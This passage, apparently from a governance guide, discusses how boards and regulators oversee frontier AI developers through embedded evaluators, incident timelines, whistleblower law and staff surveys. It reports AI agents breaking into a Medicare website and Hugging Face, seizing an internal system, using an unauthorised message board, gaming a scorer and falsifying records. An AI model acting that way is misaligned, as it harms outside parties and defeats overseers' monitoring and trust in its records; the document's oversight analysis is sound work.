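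Tests before release also come too late for risks from internal use. METR's January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* warns that thieves could steal an unreleased model, or that it could cause harm while working for the developer's own staff. UK AISI, the British testing institute, suggests testing at intervals throughout a model's life, including when a model still in training beats the previous best and after the developer connects it to new tools.

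### Five terms to compare

When outsiders have evaluated a model, an overseer should ask which systems they saw, whether they interviewed staff, who set the questions, what the company could redact and whether it could veto publication. The table compares two of METR's arrangements with those of the government examiners who work inside large American banks.

| Term | METR and OpenAI, June 2026 | METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Bank examiners |
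|---|---|---|---|
| Systems seen | The finished model, a version without guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning | Test scores for unreleased models; data on training, computing power, staff and AI use | All the bank's books and records |
| Staff interviews | None listed, but OpenAI answered a written questionnaire | About 15, excluding particularly sensitive topics | Officers and employees, under oath if necessary |
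| Who sets the questions | METR, through its own tests and questionnaire | METR, within a scope for interviews fixed beforehand | The examiners |
| Redaction rights | OpenAI reviewed the text for confidential information | Anthropic could remove any non-public information | None |
| Veto over publication | OpenAI could block conclusions that relied on non-public information | METR could always say that Anthropic had redacted something, and whether a finding depended on it | None, but the examiners' agency keeps most findings confidential |

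A veto over publication gives a company more control than redacting evidence does, because the company can also block the conclusions. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about Sol. METR understood informally that they were checking only for confidential information, and it changed no conclusions in response to their review. It still warned readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked some of its conclusions, and that they shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The informal understanding seems to have held, but METR's conclusion was fairly reassuring, and nobody knows whether the understanding would hold for an alarming one.

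The right to disclose redactions, which METR had at Anthropic, is valuable because without it readers can't tell whether a report is complete or has had its most damaging findings removed.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an earlier pilot assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. A company may offer different evaluators different terms. Anthropic has had three tiers of arrangements for outside evaluators since October 2026, so a director who hears that someone is evaluating its models should ask which tier applies.

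Directors should also ask who commissioned the work. Anthropic invited METR in. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the August risk report but had not done so, according to Mowshowitz, who urged the trustees to request one next time. If they had, someone other than the company's managers would have decided that a review should take place.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

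METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI systems doing research, and what might slow it down. It published its answers in November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR's work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and required the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year of one person's time. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

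Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it received from Anthropic. The list includes test scores for unreleased models, the history of improvements in training efficiency, computing power by area of research, spending on AI agents, staff surveys, and records crediting progress to particular employees. METR also met frequently with the two Anthropic researchers it believed knew the most about measuring the acceleration of AI R&D. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information as too sensitive.

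The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into a single number. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the models' scores rise about as much in one year as they previously did in two.

The estimate depends partly on how METR did the analysis, so the direction of the change is better established than its size. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR's explanation for the 1.4 was that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

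METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other kinds of work. The earlier rate may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

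Access to unreleased models changed the result. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the underlying rate of progress hadn't changed. Even a careful outsider could therefore have missed the acceleration.

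### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this figure substantially uncertain. It also thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Taken literally, 80% of an increase to 1.9 times the old rate would mean that AI alone had raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one.

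Staff gave far higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, their average estimate was that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's.

The poll and the index could still both be right. If AI makes half of a project 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the project takes 54% as long as before (0.5 + 0.5/12), which is only 1.8 times as fast. The unchanged half could include waiting for a training run to finish or for a manager to decide. An overseer should therefore be wary of any productivity figure that covers only the tasks AI does well.

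The interviews helped METR interpret the numbers. Staff said that AI was mainly assisting researchers, not making fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. The difference affects risk because a researcher who works alongside a model can notice when it does something odd.

METR found no strong evidence that shortages of ideas, data or computing power would halt progress in the following 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its understanding of these limits changed several times as more information arrived. Mowshowitz also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes the result somewhat more believable.

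### Anthropic's public and private conclusions

In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version was less definite. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

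Brinsa also writes that METR used the private figures to calculate a speedup of 1.97 on one of the company's main indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

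Timing explains some of the gap between the two organizations. Anthropic's report covered events up to 15 July, while METR's estimate of a doubling is for October, after Anthropic had trained more capable models. But the 1.97 came from Anthropic's own figures for the earlier period. The public wording was defensible if 1.97 counts as less than two, but it omitted the doubt a director would most have wanted to know about.

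The two also interpreted the thresholds in Anthropic's safety framework differently. METR accepted that the risk in July was low, but thought the early-warning threshold for automated research had plausibly been passed. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' assessment. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, she wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

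A confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Directors should therefore decide in advance what the company will do once its models have plausibly crossed a threshold. If directors wait for proof, managers can truthfully keep reporting that the evidence is uncertain.

### Evidence the public can't see

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and acknowledged that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted material.

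Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other companies how to go faster, increasing the risk that worried METR. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including how the company measured up to its safety framework.

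McCandlish's argument is a good reason to hide training methods from competitors. But he also called the information commercially sensitive, and a reader can't tell which redactions protected the public and which protected the business. The public has to rely heavily on METR's judgement about a question METR is unsure of.

Anthropic's directors can ask for the full 100-page report under their right to inspect company records, and they could bring in an adviser to check whether the hidden evidence supports the published conclusion. The EU AI Office could try using its power to demand documents. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to see the full report as well, and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Any of these would let an overseer check METR's reasoning without giving competitors the guide that worries McCandlish.

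Evaluators may also limit what they say about a developer. METR (2026) tells its staff not to use non-public information when commenting on developers and not to make blanket statements about a company. It also warns them that even confirming a lack of access can reveal something. These rules help persuade companies to share secrets, but they mean an overseer can't take METR's silence about a company as approval.

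METR relies on donations and refuses payment for this work, so it avoids an auditor's main conflict of interest. But it still needs developers to invite it. On METR's published list, 12 of 15 model evaluations were partnerships with the developer. The other three, done without the developer's involvement, all covered Chinese models that anyone could download. An evaluator that offends a developer of closed models may lose early access to its next model, which gives the evaluator a reason to soften its criticism even if it isn't paid.

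### OpenAI's agreements and Altman's pledge

OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November 2026. Apollo Research specializes in studying scheming by AI models, METR in measuring dangerous abilities, Goodfire in the internal workings of models, and Transluce in tools for studying model behavior. Together they could check a claim about a model in several ways, such as by comparing its behavior with its internal workings.

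Under the most unusual term in Apollo's agreement, reported by Mowshowitz, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof before it publishes what an employee said. If an employee says that managers skipped a test to meet a launch date, Apollo can ask OpenAI to confirm this or check whether the test is missing from the records. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can at least disclose the refusal.

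OpenAI has a reasonable motive for this attestation rule, since an employee can be mistaken or may know only part of the story, and a published error would be hard to correct. But the rule gives the company the most control over claims that no document records. Asking for confirmation may also reveal who talked, and employees who remember the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed might prefer to say nothing.

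A board could make the rule safer by asking Apollo how many confirmations it requested and how many OpenAI refused. Two refusals out of 40 requests might be honest disagreements, but 20 would need an explanation. The board's safety committee should also be able to hear the unconfirmed claims in private.

People disagree over whether the agreements fulfil Altman's pledge. He acted within about two months and chose organizations with relevant expertise, which is more than most developers have done. Mowshowitz titled his commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. "Somewhat" is fair because the evaluators can talk to employees but need the company's help to repeat what they hear.

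Altman promised only to match Anthropic, so the obvious comparison is METR's assessment there. But McCandlish said that assessment began well before the embedded-evaluator commitment and was separate from it. It therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic has kept its own promise, and critics of OpenAI can't simply treat it as the standard Altman agreed to meet. It would be fairer to judge both companies by what their embedded evaluators manage to publish over the next year, including anything the companies would have preferred to keep private.

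### Government testers

Testers from the British and American institutes can bring expertise that private evaluators lack, including classified knowledge of weapons and hacking. Developers have sometimes given them access to more than a finished model. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had let the British institute use prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models that don't refuse requests, and controls for turning off particular protections. The American institute found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI said it fixed within one business day.

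This gives testers deep access to particular safeguards, but less insight into the company than people working inside it would have. A tester who can switch off a filter can measure how much it contributes, but won't learn from that whether staff are already using a more capable model or whether a manager overruled someone who wanted to delay the release. Even the 30 days of early access under the voluntary American scheme would come when training is largely over, so officials would learn about problems that arose during training only if the developer described them.

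Because cooperation is voluntary, a company unhappy with a report could legally delay sending its next model or allow less time for testing it. Overseers should ask the institutes which version they received, when they received it and what they asked for but didn't get. Without those answers, overseers can't tell whether a government that "tested" a model spent an afternoon on it or several months.

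### The comparison with bank examiners

Resident bank examiners are probably the closest existing model for embedded evaluators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), an American bank regulator, stations teams of examiners full time at the largest banks. By law they can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. If they find dangerous practices, the OCC can order the bank to stop. An evaluator at an AI company can only write a report, and the White House accord does not change that.

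The banks' experience also shows that examiners who work inside a company and have legal powers can still miss a problem or fail to act on warnings. In 2012 traders at JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on complex bets, although the OCC had about 65 examiners at the bank. Senate investigators found that the bank had failed to give the OCC important information about the trades, and that the OCC hadn't followed up when the traders repeatedly broke the bank's own risk limits.

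Examiners can also become too sympathetic to the bank they see every day. Carmen Segarra, who examined Goldman Sachs for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, secretly recorded meetings in which she thought her colleagues were too deferential. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012 and denied that her findings about Goldman were the reason. Embedded evaluators face a similar danger, and some may also hope to work for the developer. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, as would barring them from taking a job at a developer for a year or two after evaluating it, but both would make it harder to recruit specialists.

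Bank examiners publish less than METR does, since regulators usually keep a bank's ratings and examination reports confidential. The public can tolerate this secrecy more easily because someone with the power to act has read everything. Redactions do more damage at an AI company, where the unredacted report may never reach anyone who could order a change.

### Whether six people can cover a laboratory

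Critics of embedding doubt that a handful of people can oversee a frontier laboratory. They are right if overseeing means reading everything. Six evaluators each reading 200 transcripts a day would cover 300,000 in a year of 250 working days. Anthropic searched about 481 million, roughly 1,600 times as many, when it reviewed its models' cybersecurity incidents.

Headcount alone is a poor measure of oversight. In 2012, JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees, with one OCC examiner for every 4,000. Six evaluators at a developer with 6,000 employees would mean one for every 1,000. But bank examiners can manage with fewer people because banks employ large internal audit teams, follow common accounting rules and must answer requests for information. Evaluators at AI companies have much less of this to build on, and they also need to watch AI agents, which aren't included in employee counts.

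Six people can still answer a narrow question well. One evaluator could read 300 randomly chosen transcripts in two days, which would probably reveal a problem that affects 1% of transcripts. But if one transcript in a million were dangerous, the team would have about a 26% chance of seeing one even if it read all 300,000. To find rare problems, the evaluators need tips from staff, automated searches, and freedom to follow a lead without asking a manager first.

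The argument for starting small is that nobody yet knows how to do this work well. METR called its June evaluation "an excellent step forward" and supported trying out such arrangements without the friction of formal oversight. Apollo says companies won't share their training data with inexperienced evaluators, who can't gain experience without it. It suggests starting with an old training run, or with the data between two versions of a model that behave very differently. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessors complement a company's own safety staff rather than replace them, so six evaluators don't have to repeat all of the staff's work.

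A small team also limits the number of people who could leak a secret. Apollo points out that a company can keep bulk training data on its own computers, but can't make an evaluator forget an important idea that fits in a sentence. The security concern is real. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

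These are good reasons to start small, but they weaken after the first year. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so lack of money need not keep its teams small. A board that accepts a pilot should set an end date and decide beforehand what the evaluators must be able to do by then. It could usefully require that they be able to pick an unreleased model themselves, trace a claim about it back to the training records, and give the board their full findings without a manager's approval.

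## Learning from incidents and from staff

Six embedded evaluators can review only a small fraction of what a developer's models do, so they depend on leads. Many of the best leads come from past incidents or from employees who saw them happen. Directors and regulators can follow up both kinds, even at a company without embedded evaluators.

### What an incident adds to a test

An incident can expose a danger that nobody had considered, whereas staff design tests around dangers they have already thought of, and the model may detect that it is being tested. An incident also shows how the whole company responds, including the alarms, the person on duty and the manager who decides whether to stop work. No test of a model's abilities would have revealed that OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alarm two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and advised that the evaluation could continue.

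Incidents can mislead too, because overseers hear only about the ones somebody noticed, and the circumstances may be unusual. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's commercial products, so the attack is weak evidence of what a customer's model would do, though much better evidence of how closely OpenAI watched its own experiments.

After any incident, an overseer should ask when it began, who noticed, when leaders knew, when the company told outsiders and what changed afterwards. The gaps between the dates help show what failed. If months passed before anyone noticed, the monitoring was poor. If staff noticed at once but leaders heard weeks later, the company has a reporting problem.

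### The Medicare breach

While researching medical spending in June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It opened non-public files, though the government says it reached no personal information. In November a minister gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Most of the dates below come from those documents, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

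| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent opens the files. | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident. | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the website. | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email. | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency tells Australia's cyber security centre. | 89 |
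| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it. | 93 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing. | 96 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public. | 98 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. It was early on 19 June in Australia, so the delay was 83 days by Australian dates. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) put the breach on 18 July, which would make OpenAI's delay look a month shorter than it was. Overseers should take such dates from the original records where possible.

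OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of past agent runs, so nobody appears to have noticed it when it happened. The 29-day delay that followed is harder to excuse. OpenAI needed some time to establish what the agent had done, but a two-line warning in mid-August would have let the Australians close the website while the investigation continued.

OpenAI also delivered the news poorly by emailing a mailbox meant for tips from the public. Nobody at the agency saw the message for almost 36 hours. Officials then added to the delay and did not tell the prime minister's office until nine days after the email. A company that reports something serious should telephone a named person and check that they have understood.

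The agency closed the website and moved the data to more secure systems. KBIA reported that OpenAI announced a new framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation or evade oversight. Directors could check whether the framework works by asking how many days passed between the discovery of each new case and the first warning to those affected.

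### The Hugging Face breach

The following dates come from OpenAI's technical report on this breach and its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who knew what |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | Staff trace an alarm to a cybersecurity evaluation. The on-call team advises that it need not stop. |
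| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal system, and shut it down. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume. |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected. |
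| 19 July | Another alarm goes off at OpenAI. Nobody yet connects it with Hugging Face. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

OpenAI's staff told the victim the same day they understood what had happened. Nearly all of the delay came before that, while different employees each knew part of what had happened. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although another team had seen activity on it about six weeks earlier. The leaders restarted the evaluations without that information.

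OpenAI says that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of the early signs could have triggered a faster response. To judge the June decision fairly, an overseer needs to know how many similar alarms staff had dismissed correctly. If 499 out of 500 such alarms were harmless, dismissing the June one was understandable, and OpenAI needed a better way to sort them. The July decision is harder to defend, because models taking over one of the company's own systems was almost certainly not routine.

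Senior managers may have had a more general warning. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 House Democrats that repeats a claim from *The New York Times*. Two employees had reportedly told executives months earlier that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, and the executives had replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. OpenAI's public timeline has no entry for the chief executive or the board. Directors should fill that gap themselves by recording when each of them first heard.

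OpenAI's changes since July include new monitors. In late October it said that when it replayed the events, the monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had already tuned its monitoring using what it learned from the attack, and it is easier to catch an attack you have studied. A board should ask how the monitors did on incidents their designers had not seen, and how many false alarms they raised.

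### The company's account and the outsiders' account

On 26 August OpenAI published its 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that can't be trusted. Because METR and Redwood wrote their report together, an overseer shouldn't count their findings as separate confirmations.

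Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the models' private reasoning, and 1.2 million message-board entries. They also spoke to nine researchers. They could ask for more data, but they could not question the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems directly.

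Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's summary emphasised that agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records. All the cases they found were small and obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. Anyone who uses such records to investigate a model should therefore ask whether the model could have altered them.

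The visit was meant to last two days and cover about 285 records that OpenAI had selected. OpenAI then invited the investigators back twice and gave them nearly 1,200 records chosen by a simple search, some of which they had already seen. They revised their report substantially each time. If they had stopped after the first visit, readers would have had a much less detailed account and no way of knowing that anything was missing.

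They had too much material to read themselves, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they took some time to catch, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI also limited the outsiders' investigation to a period beginning on 26 June and agreed seven questions with them about the agents' behaviour. The investigation did not cover the events of May, the quality of the safeguards or OpenAI's own response. The outsiders therefore could not check when staff noticed the problem or when leaders learned of it, and the public has only OpenAI's account of both.

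A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents. The NTSB can demand records and publishes without the airline's approval. It also uses the expertise of the manufacturer's engineers but excludes the manufacturer's lawyers from the investigation. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

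Full inquiries of this kind are slow. METR and Redwood published four weeks after agreeing terms with OpenAI, while the NTSB often takes more than a year, and a developer might release several new models in that time. But the NTSB usually publishes a preliminary account of the facts within about a month. An AI regulator could do the same and report on the causes later.

### Which delays the law would have caught

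The incident laws would have done little about the Medicare breach. California's definition of an incident would probably not cover it, since the agent hurt nobody and there is no sign that it deceived OpenAI. New York's law copies much of that definition and was not yet in force. Neither state requires a developer to warn the victim, and the EU's rules would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

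If a law with New York's 72-hour deadline had covered the breach, and the deadline had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. California's 15-day deadline would have required a report 14 days earlier. Neither deadline would have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI recorded the incident.

In the Hugging Face case, the most useful report would have covered the internal break-in that staff discovered on 5 July. If the EU's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches had applied, that report would have been due on 10 July, the day before agents broke into Hugging Face. Officials could hardly have stopped the attack in a day, but the report's writer would have had to ask what else the agents had been doing, and might have found the team that saw the message board in May.

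A deadline that starts when a developer learns of an incident has no effect until the developer notices it. Under New York's rule, a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred also triggers the deadline, so the rule might cover a company whose staff have the facts but avoid drawing the conclusion. It would not have helped in June, when apparently nobody had looked at what the agent did to the Australian website.

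Lawmakers could instead require developers to search for incidents. If a developer had 14 days to review each run that might have reached outside systems, and then 72 hours to report any incident it found, the longest delay would be 17 days, provided the review caught the problem. Developers would need software to do most of the reading, but OpenAI's review of billions of runs suggests that this is possible. Without such a duty, deadlines that start at discovery give a company a small reason not to search hard. Making developers pay for damage whether or not they noticed it would encourage them to search.

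### Legal protection for staff

Employees noticed the first signs of the Hugging Face problem long before any regulator could have. California's SB 53 protects some employees in that position, specifically those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting that it has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, whether they tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. It also may not use a contract to prevent such reports.

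If a covered employee sues under SB 53 and shows that speaking up about a danger contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. An engineer on a product team who finds the same danger may not be covered. The law also does not protect someone who goes to a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR.

Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously, and must give each person who does so a monthly update on the company's response. Every quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. This is the only legal requirement that safety concerns reach a board.

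The reporting channel can be slow. If an employee had used it to report the message board in late May, after the company had sent the directors that quarter's reports, the directors might not have heard until the end of September. A board should tell the people running the channel to pass on anything urgent within a day. Directors should also read the reports themselves, because a manager's summary would bring back the distortions the channel is supposed to avoid.

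The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and generally give feedback within three months. Staff may also report directly to the authorities, and the AI Office accepts anonymous reports. The Directive covers a wider range of workers than SB 53 and protects people who go public in some circumstances. It does not require reports to reach directors, and it will probably do little for a researcher employed in San Francisco.

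Illinois's new law has a whistleblower section too, which takes effect in January 2027, though the annual audits won't cover it.

### The three dismissed researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers, whom press reports named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

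The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, published in *Hindustan Times* as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI was looking for the source of a news story about the internal design of its Astra model. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had sent disappearing messages on Signal to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

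All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the story. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him verbally it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable.

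Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier and had reported opening one sensitive message by mistake. An OpenAI spokeswoman then told the *Journal* that the access itself was not a problem, which leaves the reason for Wang's dismissal unclear.

OpenAI may have had good reasons, which it hasn't published, for firing three safety researchers. A company is entitled to investigate a leak, and disappearing messages destroy evidence that could clear or incriminate someone. But The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company has referred only to a "pattern of misconduct", without giving details. An outsider can't tell whether it fired them for breaching confidence or for being critics.

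Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that the researchers warned OpenAI in the letter that staff no longer knew where they stood. This evidence is second-hand and comes from people in a dispute with the company. It is still plausible, because employees who can't tell which rule their colleagues broke will tend to avoid outsiders, even if the dismissals were fair.

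The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to pull back from METR. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluators. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month, but it is still unclear whether its staff will speak frankly to METR. Anthropic has given its staff a clearer rule, telling them to share information with METR except in listed categories such as the design of its models.

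The directors on OpenAI's safety committee, who received the researchers' letter, can learn much more than the public can. They could read the investigators' file and ask whether employees who had never criticised the company received the same punishment for similar breaches. They should also find out whether the researchers had criticised anyone who made the decision.

### Interviewing staff

Interviewers should choose whom to see from a full staff list, and should also see contractors and people who have recently left. They should meet junior staff before managers, who might otherwise tell their teams what to expect. No manager or company lawyer should be in the room. A company lawyer represents the company, which can decide later what to do with anything the employee said.

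Interviewers learn more by asking staff about events than about attitudes. Almost everyone will agree that the company takes safety seriously, but fewer will have an easy answer to "When did someone last want to stop a test, and what happened?" The interviewer should ask what the employee saw herself, what she heard from others, which document would confirm her account and who would disagree with it.

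An honest employee can give a misleading answer because she knows only part of what happened. Someone who helped shut down OpenAI's compromised system on 5 July could truthfully have said that her team had dealt with the problem. To learn how serious the problem was, an interviewer would also have had to find the team that had seen the message board in May.

Loyalty and financial interest tend to make staff give more reassuring answers about safety. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, 95% of employees signed a letter demanding his return, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Many believed in him, but many also had shares they hoped to sell, and his departure had put the sale in doubt. Anyone who refused to sign would also have stood out. An employee who has $5 million in shares and thinks a delayed release would cut their value by 2% expects to lose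 $100,000 if her answer causes a delay.

People with a grievance may exaggerate problems, or they may have less to lose by telling the truth. An interviewer should ask about their motives but check their claims against the records, as with anyone else's. Former staff can be especially useful if they are free to talk. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company.

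Interviewers must also explain what they will do with the answers. The outside inquiry into Altman's dismissal reportedly gave employees no way to share information confidentially, so some may have kept quiet. Interviewers can promise to leave a name out of the report, but they can't promise that nobody will guess it, since describing a meeting that only two people attended can identify the source.

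### Anonymous surveys

An anonymous survey can reach staff who would never agree to an interview. An outside firm should run it, keep individual answers from the company and report no results for groups smaller than about ten. It should also paraphrase written comments, since colleagues may recognise someone's style. Asking the same questions every six months would let a board see whether an event like the October dismissals had made staff more afraid.

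The response rate to a staff survey matters as much as the answers, because the most frightened employees may well be the ones who don't reply. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 safety staff reply, and 9 of them say they would be afraid to report a serious concern. That is 15% of those who replied, but the true figure for all 100 could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the other 40 were afraid, to 49%, if all of them were.

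For the most sensitive questions, the firm can use a method called randomised response. Each employee privately tosses a coin before answering a question such as "Has a manager discouraged you from recording a safety concern?" She answers "yes" if the coin lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" then reveals almost nothing about any one person, but the firm can still estimate the true share, *p*, from the share of people who said "yes", *y*:

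*p* = 2*y* − 1

If 60% say "yes", about 20% of staff have had this experience. Protecting respondents this way makes the estimate less precise. With 100 replies the margin of error is about 19 percentage points, so the true figure could be from 1% to 39%. With 400 replies the margin falls to about 10 points. The method therefore suits a survey of the whole company better than one of a small safety team, where a director will usually learn more from private conversations.

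## Measuring safety performance with indicators

A board that surveys staff every six months can track the share who would be afraid to report a safety concern. A figure like this, measured the same way each time, is an indicator. Directors can read ten indicators in the time it takes to read one incident report, but they need to know what each one doesn't measure.

### Lagging and leading indicators

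A lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened, such as the number of outside systems a developer's agents broke into this year. A leading indicator describes the condition of the safeguards that should prevent the next break-in. Four leading indicators suit a frontier developer:

- the share of known safety problems that staff have not repaired by the deadline
- the share of internal use of AI models that the company monitors
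- the time between detecting a problem and telling someone who can stop the work
- the share of planned evaluations that staff finish before managers decide on a release

Lagging indicators are hard to dispute, but they change only after people have been harmed, and severe accidents are so rare that most developers would report zero in most years. Leading indicators change early enough for a board to act. They are less reliable, though, since a developer can have no overdue repairs simply because nobody has looked for problems.

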